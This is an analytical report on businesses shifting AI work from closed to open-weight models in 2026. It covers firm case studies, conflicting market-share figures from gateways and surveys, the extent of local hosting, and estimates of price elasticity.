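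The dating app Tinder has moved a smaller part of its work. In January it expected to spend about $1 million on AI this year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, according to 机器之心. It now sends some requests from ordinary users to open-weight models. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks today's leading closed models are capable enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. As open models reach the same level, Tinder will have less reason to pay more for closed ones for those tasks. 机器之心 does not specify which open models Tinder uses or where they run.

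Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Implements AI Spending Budgets for Employees* puts the whole 2026 AI budget of Tinder's parent company at about $10 million, up from $5 million. This supports the scale of the problem but not the exact figures. Tinder's figure is probably its July spending multiplied out to a full year, while the budget covers Match Group's expected spending for the calendar year. Match Group has also restricted access to the most expensive models and plans to slow hiring.

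Uber uses hosted open models. Gergely reports that the company cut the cost of an AI session by 52% and of a single request by 34%, and that its total AI bill has been flat since March despite much higher use. Uber tests models every week on its own work and gives cheaper ones the smaller parts of a task. It also reduced how much models reason by default, and it shortens any conversation that passes 400,000 tokens. Gergely thinks open models produced the largest saving, but Uber made the changes together, so the 52% doesn't measure the effect of open models alone.

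### Firms that trained an open model further

Some firms train a general open-weight model further on their own data to make it better at their work. This is called post-training.

Pinterest uses open models for its shopping and search assistant. In its *Q2 2026 Transcript* (2026), a record of its call with investors, Pinterest claims that these models cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones, and that they perform better on its tasks because they are trained on its own data. It trains them in its "secure cloud infrastructure", which suggests rented processors, but it does not say where the finished models run or whether the 8% includes the cost of training. A fixed training cost matters little to a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it could cancel the saving for a small firm.

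Closed-model bills can grow quickly. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the gross margin of Harvey, a legal software company, fell from about 50% in January to minus 50% by June. It was then spending $1.50 to serve customers for every dollar it earned. Customers' token use had risen twentyfold during the year.

In August Harvey released Tenet, a model it made by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3 on legal work. Harvey's margin then turned positive, though it also changed other aspects of how it used AI. Harvey claims that Tenet outperforms Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest work. Each company has an interest in its own claim,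 and both may be right if Tenet does better on average but fails on the most difficult cases.

Nolan also reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and financial information, has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a job for which it previously used Claude. Constantin reports that Abridge is building a medical model on Nvidia's open weights, and that Decagon, a customer-service company, sends 80% of its customers' queries to its own models. Neither Nolan nor Constantin makes clear where these models run.

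These firms sell AI products, so model charges are a large part of the cost of each sale. They can also spread the cost of training over many customers. A manufacturer that uses AI for internal paperwork has less to gain from copying them.

### Firms that tested open models and waited

Many firms are still experimenting. Kulp (2026) interviewed several in August for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. SmartBear, which makes tools for software developers, is testing which prompts it could move to open models without losing quality. For the previous year and a half, it focused more on finding out what AI could do than on the cost. It now has features it expects to sell for years, so it has a reason to look for a cheaper way to provide them.

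Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, constantly hears about open models from clients but told Kulp, "I don't see it at scale at this point." PwC advises large established companies, which may explain why its experience differs from that of San Francisco startups.

The cybersecurity company Tanium is evaluating Inkling, an open model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling matched closed models on some tasks, but Tanium still has to decide how to host it and what rules should govern its use. Tanium has also found that Chinese models tend to perform better, but it hasn't decided whether to offer them to customers. Smartsheet, which sells project management software, is exploring open models as protection against changes in token prices, but for now it mainly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon.

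Comment.io, a new company building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, stayed with closed models after considering the labour cost. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth having if the company then spent two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. Gordner also pointed out that monthly subscriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI currently include tokens at a large discount, and expects to reconsider open models when the discount ends.

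### Which firms run the models themselves?

The table lists what is known about the machines behind each firm's open models.

| Firm | Open models | Where they run |
|---|---|---|
| Pegatron | GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | Its own processors |
| Digital Realty | Not disclosed | Private infrastructure |
| AT&T | Gemma, Nemotron, Llama and OTel | Rented processors for building OTel 2.0; otherwise not fully disclosed |
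| Pinterest | Not disclosed | Cloud infrastructure for training; not specified for daily use |
| Uber | Several | Hosted API |
| Lindy | DeepSeek-V4 | Not disclosed |
| Detail | GLM and custom models | Not disclosed |
| Tinder | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Harvey | Tenet, based on Kimi K3 | Not disclosed |
| Thomson Reuters | Thomson-1, based on Qwen | Not disclosed |
| Abridge | A model based on Nvidia's weights | Not disclosed |
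| Decagon | Its own models, origin not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| SmartBear, Tanium and Smartsheet | Still testing | Not disclosed |

Some of the undisclosed cases may be local deployments, but hosting is common. NPR reports that some American users of Chinese models run them on their own machines, while many pay hosting companies to keep their data in the United States.

Digital Realty, which owns and operates data centres, is the clearest case of local deployment apart from Pegatron. 机器之心 reports that it has built an internal chat system on open-weight models and chooses between open and closed models according to how sensitive the task is. Some company information goes only to models on private infrastructure, and customer data never goes to an outside provider's leading model. The firm gives data control and security as its reasons and has published no cost comparison. It already has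 the buildings, power and cooling needed to run models locally, which few other firms have.

Banks and hospitals have similar reasons to keep data on site. Iz Beltagy, director of AI research at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, told Kulp that heavily regulated businesses are among those most interested in open models because local hosting matters to them. Documented installations are harder to find. The American bank PNC has talked publicly about using open models, according to 机器之心, which does not specify whether the models run on the bank's own machines.

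## How much of the business market has shifted?

Published figures for open models' share in 2026 range from 4% to 79%. Some count tokens and others count spending, firms or survey answers, and each covers a different group of buyers. Open models now process most of the tokens on two popular gateways, but closed models still receive most of the spending. Data on thousands of buyers should still give a fairer picture than press accounts, because firms that tell journalists about moving work to open models may not be typical.

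### How one market can have four shares

Suppose ten firms together use a billion tokens in a month. One firm runs agents all day and sends 500 million tokens to an open model, while the other nine send a combined 500 million to closed models. The table uses the average prices that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published in November, as reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

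| | Firms | Tokens | Price per million | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 1 | 500 million | $0.13 | $65 |
| Closed models | 9 | 500 million | $0.70 | $350 |
| Open model's share | 10% | 50% | | 16% |

If one of ten firms uses an open model and a second tried one once in the spring, a survey asking which firms had used one this year would put the share at 20%.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how much work has moved. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average request from an agent in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Moving one coding agent to an open model can therefore change the token share more than moving a whole department's questions. Completed tasks would be a better measure, but none of the series below includes them.

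### What the gateways record

Vercel's gateway shows the fastest change. The table combines figures from three monthly reports: Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the September report as summarised in Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

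| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Open-weight models' share of tokens reached a daily peak of 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time. Vercel sometimes revises its figures for earlier months, which may be why Kitson gives 13% for April.

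Until June, open models gained tokens but little revenue, because most of the growth came from DeepSeek's cheap models. Their share of spending rose in July, when customers began to use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token on the gateway as DeepSeek's models. Vercel takes this as a sign that open models have started to replace closed ones for some work. Anthropic still received 64% of all spending in August.

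Vercel's figures have several limits. The token and spending shares include only four developers that serve their own open models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu), so they leave out Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. Vercel also values every request at list price, which may differ from what the customer paid. And many of its customers build apps for the public. Consumer apps accounted for 43% of the gateway's tokens in June but 26% of spending.

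Roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model in production in June, whichever company hosted it. Yet open models already processed 29% of the gateway's tokens.

On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Gillin reports that eight of the ten most-used models in its August rankings were open. But open models account for just over a quarter of spending there. That is a higher share than on Vercel, but OpenRouter's customers include individual developers as well as companies, and all of them have chosen a service designed for switching between models.

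Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, has a larger base of corporate customers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise : Databricks révèle l’essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur* (2026) reports data from more than 10,000 organisations that use Databricks' gateway. Open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to about 33% in September, then settled at 30.9% in early November.

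In this comparison, Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts itself. It excludes tokens that customers send through the gateway to closed models on their makers' own machines, so the open share of all gateway tokens could be lower than 31%.

Another Databricks figure exaggerates how quickly firms are spreading their work across model providers. The share of companies that had used only one provider fell from 64% in July to 28% on 2 November. But Databricks counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, even if the company tried it only once. A company that has tried a second provider cannot return to the single-provider group, so the share would tend to fall even if firms' habits stayed the same.

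### How many firms pay for access

Ramp, which provides company payment cards and expense software, can see what its customers buy. It counts firms that pay for model-serving platforms, which give access to hundreds of models, including most of the well-known open ones. In January, 4.5% of the firms that spent money on AI paid for such a platform. Nolan reports that the share was 6.1% by July, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports 6.4% for August.

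In August, only 3.6% of Ramp's business customers paid platforms that sell open models, while 43.8% paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Ramp thinks 3.6% is probably too high for open models, because the platforms sell closed models too. But the count misses firms that buy open models through a big cloud platform or run them on their own hardware, so the true figure could be higher.

The firms that pay for these platforms are unusually heavy users of AI. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), their median spending on AI in June was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all firms that spent on AI. This helps explain how open models can have a large share of tokens while few firms use them.

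Of the firms paying for a model-serving platform, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp concludes that open models do not appear to be replacing the large providers. The figure shows that few of these firms have left the large providers completely, but it doesn't measure how much work firms have moved to open models. A firm that sends 90% of its requests to an open model and 10% to Claude still counts as an Anthropic customer.

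Ramp's sample of more than 70,000 American firms is also unrepresentative of business as a whole. According to InternetUA's summary of a TechCrunch article, it leans towards technology firms and leaves out large companies that manage their expenses with other suppliers, such as American Express.

### What surveys found before and after the shift

Closed models dominated the business market in surveys from 2025 and early 2026. Menlo's estimates of open models' share of business use fell from 19% in 2024 to 13% in mid-2025 and 11% late that year, according to Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, a table that software compiled from publishers' pages. After surveying technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, Wang, Kahl and Xu described an "emerging oligopoly" in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (January 2026).

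Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Both firms therefore benefit if people believe that a few leading laboratories will keep most of the market, though that doesn't make their figures wrong.

In Menlo Ventures' survey *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), open models' share of use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. According to 岳, their share of spending fell because their average price dropped by about two-thirds. If Menlo's older estimates are comparable, open models have only regained the share of use they had in 2024.

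The polling company Morning Consult conducted the survey in September with nearly 400 American decision-makers. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that the respondents controlled over $4 billion in AI spending, or about $10 million each. The survey therefore describes large buyers better than small ones. The source of the token figures is less clear. 岳 presents the 19% as a share of American firms' tokens, while 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) presents it as a share of tokens on platforms. Few executives could state their firm's token use from memory, so Menlo probably used other data as well.

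Menlo's estimates also show that Vercel covers very little of the market. Menlo estimates that open models handle about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, which implies a total of roughly 15,000 trillion for open and closed models together. Vercel says its gateway handles "tens of trillions" a month, or less than 1% of that total. Its 56% figure may be accurate for its own customers but is still a poor guide to business as a whole.

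Even the ranking of open models depends on whether it is based on spending or on tokens processed. In Menlo's survey, 89% of spending on open models goes to Chinese ones, including 61% to Kimi, 15% to DeepSeek and 11% to GLM. Llama, the leading American family, gets 7%. On Vercel's gateway in July, DeepSeek processed about a quarter of all tokens, more than every other open model combined. Kimi costs much more per token, so it can lead in spending while DeepSeek leads in volume.

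The 79% at the top of the published range comes from a survey of 1,494 developers that Mozilla and the research firm SlashData ran in May. According to Keenable, that is the share of developers adding AI to software who used open models, while 71% used closed ones and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had reached production, compared with 63% of those using closed ones. The survey also counts every developer who uses open models equally, whether they are testing a small model or running a service for millions of people.

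A more basic weakness of surveys is that buyers may not know what they are using. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the organisations that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

### Why the large providers' sales keep rising

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The hosting companies Together AI and Fireworks had each passed $1 billion in annual revenue by August, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). Anthropic earns $1 billion in less than six days at its third-quarter rate.

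A provider can lose share and still sell more if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's weekly totals show this clearly.

| | First week of December 2025 | Week of 23 November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 5.4 trillion | 250 trillion | 46 times |
| Open models | 1.7 trillion | 195 trillion | 116 times |
| Closed models | 3.7 trillion | 55 trillion | 15 times |
| Closed models' share | 69% | 22% | |

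Closed models' share fell by more than two-thirds, but they processed 15 times as many tokens as before. Menlo's estimates show the same pattern on a larger scale. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reports that use of open models grew 22.5-fold in a year, while use of closed models grew 12.1-fold.

If businesses' use of open models grew 22.5-fold while the average price fell from $0.45 to $0.13 per million tokens, their spending on these models grew about 6.5-fold. Open models' share of spending still fell because spending on closed models grew even faster. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 69% of business spending on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. This spending includes chatbots and coding tools as well as models bought by API.

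Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing, however. Fortune reported that its revenue rose by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising by about 144% the quarter before. Growth also slowed in dollars, as those rates imply an increase of about $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

More recent data point the same way. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September, and 2.1% more on OpenAI's. Kharazian also finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue. These firms are the most likely to have the volume and the engineers to move work to open models, so a few dozen of them switching could affect the providers more than thousands of small firms doing so.

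The large providers' sales alone can't establish how much business they have lost to open models. Their revenue might have grown even faster without open models, and slower growth could have other causes. Closed models have also become cheaper, and Kharazian points out that few firms outside technology, finance and technical services spend heavily on AI.

### How much runs on firms' own machines?

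The figures from Vercel, OpenRouter and Databricks leave out models running inside a firm's own network, so they would not include Pegatron's local GLM server.

Payment data also miss local use, because a firm that buys a server pays a hardware seller, not an AI provider. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising an interview with Ramp's economist, reports that payments to DeepSeek jumped in January 2025 and fell back the next month. They fell partly because many companies, for security reasons, used DeepSeek's model through a big cloud platform or on local servers instead of paying DeepSeek.

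VentureBeat's September survey asked more directly about local deployment, but it had only 102 respondents, who either worked for organisations with at least 100 employees or advised them as consultants. Of these, 62 planned to adopt a new computing platform within a year and named one. Among the 62, 8% (about five) were considering processors in their own or a shared data centre, and 5% (about three) were considering an open-source system they would manage themselves. Some may have chosen both. By comparison, 31% were considering Google Cloud and 29% OpenAI.

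These answers describe plans, so they don't show how many firms already run models locally. Some of the 18% considering specialist AI clouds might rent processors and run a model themselves, but VentureBeat does not separate them from firms that would buy tokens. With so few respondents, the results can show only that running models locally is not a common plan among these organisations.

Firms that customise open models also tend to rely on other companies. In Menlo's survey, 10% of AI developers had trained a model further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025. 观察者网 reports that 91% of those developers used an outside partner. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open models faster than they start hosting them. It cites Fireworks' claim to process more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which exceeds OpenRouter's daily average in late November.

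Local deployment would have to be very large to change estimates of how much of the market has shifted. At the speed Lambda measured for GLM-5.2, a server with eight B200s running continuously processes about 19 billion tokens a month. It would take about 15,000 such servers to add a tenth to Menlo's estimate for open models, or 70,000 to 100,000 at the 15% to 22% utilization that imec found for companies' own developer tools. Smaller models would need less hardware, but it would be hard to tell from sales figures how much firms have bought for this purpose, because hosting companies buy the same processors and firms also use them for other work.

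## How strongly do buyers respond to a change in price?

Open models gained share while they were much cheaper than closed ones, but they were also improving, so their growth alone can't show how much price matters. Economists measure the response to price as an elasticity. The most careful estimate, from 2025, puts the elasticity just above one for companies that host the same open model. Evidence on switching from closed to open models is more limited. It pointed to a very weak response until early 2026, but sales since then suggest a stronger one, at least among cheap models.

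### What elasticity measures

Own-price elasticity is the percentage by which a product's sales rise when its price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10% price cut raises sales by about 11%. A host that sold 100 million tokens at $1.00 per million would sell about 111 million at $0.90, and its revenue would barely change, from $100 to $99.90. The same cut would raise revenue if the elasticity were well above one and reduce revenue if it were well below one.

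Cross-price elasticity measures how much one product's sales change when another product's price changes. If DeepSeek cut its price by 10% and use of Claude fell by 2%, the cross-price elasticity would be 0.2. Market-wide elasticity measures how total use responds when all prices change together. It is lower than a single seller's elasticity, because a seller that cuts its price alone also wins customers from its rivals.

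The important figure for dependence is the cross-price elasticity between open and closed models, which measures how much demand for one changes when the price of the other changes. If it is high, a large provider that raises its price will lose business to open models, which limits how much it can charge. Market-wide elasticity, which measures how total demand responds to price, is relevant to the debate about the Jevons paradox, in which people consume more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use.

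### Hosts of the same open model

Demirer and colleagues estimated own-price elasticity from OpenRouter's public pages, which list each host's price, speed and daily tokens. They also had data on firms' use of Microsoft Azure, but used it for other questions. The estimate covers only open models, because closed models' prices rarely change and are nearly the same at every seller. In a typical week, prices changed for 10.5% of open-model use and 0.9% of closed-model use. The estimate relies on hosts that changed their prices, entered the market or left it.

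The table shows three versions, all based on 32,539 daily observations and all adjusted for speed, delay and the longest prompt a host accepts.

| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on each date, and each host's usual sales of it | 1.11 |

The 0.55 estimate comes from comparing different models. Better models cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the response to price. Comparing hosts of the same model removes that problem and doubles the estimate. The preferred estimate of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Because that range includes values below and above 1, a host could lose or gain revenue by cutting its price.

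Hosts may set prices in response to demand, cutting them when processors are idle and raising them when they have too many customers. This makes it harder to isolate how buyers respond to price, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully remove the problem. Service can also change at the same time as price. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same weights differed much more in speed, prompt length, compatibility and errors than in listed price, so some customers who appear to leave over price may be leaving because the service is unreliable. OpenRouter also lets customers have its software choose a host, partly on price, so the 1.11 estimate partly reflects the software's response to price.

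The estimate provides little evidence about switching from closed to open models. A customer who moves to a cheaper host of the same DeepSeek model raises the elasticity without changing models. An elasticity of 1.11 is also surprisingly low for hosts selling identical weights, since buyers of identical goods usually switch sellers over small price differences. If customers are slow to change hosts, they are probably even slower to change models, which requires new tests and prompts.

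Demirer and colleagues conclude that market-wide elasticity is probably below one in the short run, which would rule out a Jevons paradox for now. They call the estimates preliminary and expect firms to respond more over several years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a shorter version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, whose abstract focuses on supply, pricing and turnover among models.

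### Why comparing different models is misleading

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of OpenRouter, appears to show that buyers respond little to price. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens and compared each model's average cost with its use. Models that were 10% cheaper were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, which would mean an elasticity of about 0.06.

Comparing use across models with different prices gives only weak evidence of how buyers respond to price, because the models do different work. Suppose programmers buy 100 billion tokens from a model that costs $10 per million, and translators buy 100 billion from one that costs $0.10. These figures would show no relationship between price and use, even though the programmers might leave at once if their model's price rose by half.

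In late 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation, according to Demirer and colleagues. Measuring elasticity requires tracking how purchases of the same product change when its price changes, which this comparison between types of work does not do.

### Switching between open and closed models

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, comes closest to measuring the elasticity that matters for dependence. The prices of individual models hardly changed in the 27 weeks to February 2026 that Lisk studied. Lisk therefore combined each company's models into flagship, mid-range and cheap groups, whose average prices did change, and estimated how customers shifted between the groups.

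Own-price elasticity was 0.78, meaning that a 1% price cut raised use by about 0.78%. When the price of one group of models fell by 10%, use of another group of the same type (open or closed) fell by about 1.3%, but use of a group of the other type fell by only 0.08%. At that rate, even a 90% cut in the price of one open group would reduce use of a closed group by less than 2%.

Lisk uses each group's average price, which also falls when customers move to a cheaper model within the group, so the estimates partly measure customers' choices instead of sellers'. The own-price figure rises from 0.78 to 1.10 under a different assumption about how much of the market lies outside OpenRouter. The gap between the two cross-price figures is more stable. But in this type of model, a group's price has a larger effect on demand for the other group when its own market share is larger. Open models had about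 a quarter of the tokens in Lisk's data and now have more than three-quarters on OpenRouter, so the same method would probably show that their prices have a larger effect on demand for closed models today.

Most buyers encounter a lower price when a new model comes out, because sellers seldom reprice old ones. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 to see whether new models took users from rivals or brought new use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek showed no obvious change. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models did not decline. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without a clear loss elsewhere, though Google was then offering a free version with usage limits.

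Demirer and colleagues later found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as much usage as its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained. Anthropic's customers seem to have mostly moved from one Claude model to the next, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and scored higher on a programming test (72.9%, compared with 60.4%).

Fradkin's method can't fully separate new use from switching. OpenRouter's daily traffic grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, so a rival model could lose customers to Gemini without its total use falling. Some of Gemini's apparent new use may also have come from firms that previously bought it directly from Google.

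Over a longer period, rivals take much more. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed models on OpenRouter from 2024 to October 2026. A leading model's share of revenue typically halved within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price changes explained almost none of the loss. This is compatible with Fradkin's results, because a model can lose share in a growing market without losing sales. Leading models still on sale after a year had lost most of their share, but their typical revenue was only 8% lower.

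Price changes play a small role partly because they are rare. Zhang and colleagues found that closed models changed price in fewer than one month in twenty. Buyers got better value by adopting new models, and the price of a given level of ability fell by about 70% a year. Buyers switched models faster for some kinds of work than for others. A leading model's share of tokens halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation.

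### Do firms spread their work across models?

A firm that already uses several suppliers (multihoming) can respond faster when one of them raises its price. On Azure, the share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over half in mid-2025. But Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their usage. They interpret this as experimentation, though a substantial share of firms using several models relied on a second one for at least 15% of their usage.

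These figures count models, not suppliers. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm using two models may still have depended on one company.

OpenRouter's customers are less attached to one supplier. Using account records from January 2024 to April 2026, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that seven in ten accounts had used at least two providers and that the average account had used more than five models. An account that tried a second provider once may count the same as one that divides its work evenly between providers.

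More recent data from Vercel cover thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026. Three in four moved at least a tenth of their tokens to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Many were not economising, as a quarter of teams paid at least 20% more per token on average. Another quarter cut their average cost per token by more than 30%.

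### What happened after DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's V4 models provide a rough natural test, because they brought very low prices to a large gateway within a few weeks. V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, 20 to 50 times less than comparable Anthropic models. The data come from Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The models reached the gateway on 23 April, according to Korman's announcement, *Deepseek V4 on AI Gateway* (2026), and not in May, as Vercel's report states, so the April figures include about a week of V4.

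The table combines that report with Vercel's two later ones.

| Share of Vercel's tokens in 2026 | DeepSeek | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Under 1% | Nearly 40% | 26% |
| May | 17% | Not stated | 32% |
| June | 22.6% | 24% | 32% |
| July | About 25% | 10.7% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek kept its share at least until July, and its volume roughly tripled between May and July while the gateway's total traffic doubled. Novelty may explain some of the first month's use, but not the growth over the next two months. Programming was an exception, with DeepSeek handling 49% of coding agents' tokens in May and nearly a third of coding tokens in July, so some developers may have tried it and then stopped using it.

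Nobody can calculate an elasticity from this case, because V4 was a new product and the effect of its price can't be separated from the effects of its quality and novelty. Vercel argues that price alone could not have moved so much work in a month, because earlier cheap models on the gateway had not come close to this share. Vercel believes V4 was the first model at that price to pass customers' own quality tests. That explanation fits the figures, though Vercel has no direct data on the tests.

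For every 100 tokens the gateway processed in April, it processed 120 in May. On that scale, DeepSeek gained about 20 tokens and Anthropic about 12, while all other companies together lost about 12. Anthropic's share of spending also rose, from 61% to 65%. Among coding agents, xAI and MiniMax, which had supplied much of the cheap work, lost business. In July, DeepSeek took most of the token share that Google lost, mainly in personal assistants. Part of Google's earlier decline would probably have happened anyway, because its share had risen sharply in April.

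Google's and xAI's main models are closed, so customers did switch between open and closed models, at the cheap end of the market, although such switching looked very hard in Lisk's data. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how good a model a task requires and then choose on price among the models that qualify. If so, cheap open models will threaten the large providers' cheap models long before they threaten the best ones.

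Customers also resisted a higher price. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at a higher price than Gemini 3.0 Flash. At the end of the month, the old model still had 90% of the family's tokens and the new one had 7%. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 30% of its family's tokens almost immediately in February. The two launches differed in more than price, but the slow move to 3.5 Flash suggests that many customers saw no reason to pay more for work the old model did well enough.

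### OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026

OpenAI provided a better test of price when it discounted two models soon after releasing them. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August, and OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares their use before, during and after the discounts. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut Terra's list prices to $2 for input and $12 for output, and Luna's to $0.20 and $1.20, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Sol, the most powerful version, came out on the same day as the other two and stayed at full price until 17 August, so its use shows roughly how theirs would have changed without a discount.

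The elasticities in the table are calculated from OpenRouter's figures, after allowing for Sol's growth.

| Model | Price cut from 30 July | Daily tokens, compared with before | Spending, compared with before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | |

Luna's result nearly matches the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, and Terra's is much higher. Both models earned more at the lower price. Sol's use also jumped with its own 50% discount.

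Use of the models after the discount ended makes these elasticities doubtful. The price of both models doubled, though it stayed below the original level. At an elasticity of 1.1, use should have fallen by more than half. Instead, average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. Only about 32% of the customers who had used the models were still using them, so the growth came from a minority of heavy users. Some may have just launched products they had been building on these models. The models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, and their use might have grown quickly even at full price.

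Some of the increase may have come from OpenAI's direct customers switching to OpenRouter to buy the same model at the 50% discount, rather than from new business for OpenAI.

OpenRouter stresses that about three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies. But it also reports that use of those companies' models rose slightly during the discount, so most of the extra tokens appear to have been additional use. The comparison groups open and closed competitors together, so it can't show whether OpenAI won work back from open models.

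### Why average prices don't give an elasticity

Changes in the average price per token are not a reliable measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. On Vercel's gateway, the average fell by 13.6% in July and use rose by 59%, which would imply an elasticity above three. But in May the average rose by almost 20% and use still rose by 20%, which would imply that customers buy more when prices go up. Use was growing fast in both months for other reasons. The average also depends on which models customers choose. Vercel calculates that July's average would have been almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models, so nearly all of the fall came from customers choosing cheaper models.

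In Ramp's data, too, it is hard to separate the effect of price from other changes. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68, according to Fortune (2026). During August, the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. This suggests that cheaper tokens do not automatically raise spending, even among heavy users. But some of these firms were also limiting employees' access to AI, so their spending might have fallen even if prices had not.

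### Why buyers may respond more strongly now

The 2025 estimates may understate how strongly buyers respond to price today, partly because bills are larger. Testing a new model for a week takes about $3,560 of an engineer's time at the $89 an hour used earlier. If switching from a closed model to the new one cut the bill by 90%, a firm spending $1,000 a month would recover that cost in about four months, and a firm spending $100,000 a month would recover it in just over a day. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports that rising bills have led businesses to compare prices on platforms such as OpenRouter.

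Open models have also improved since the 2025 estimates, whose data end before the release of V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A firm won't use a model that fails its tests, however large the discount, but once a model passes, a 90% price gap can lead the firm to move a whole category of work at once. A router makes it easier to move that work. An elasticity estimated from small price changes would miss such a sudden shift.

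There are signs that large customers respond to price. According to 智东西, OpenRouter found that its high-spending customers' use of open models grew four times as fast as their use of closed ones between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and that more than 500 organisations switched from closed to open models.

However, even the 2025 estimates may be too high for an average firm. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to models' price and ability. They expect large companies with negotiated contracts, which are mostly missing from OpenRouter's data, to switch models more slowly because these companies have to revalidate their systems first.

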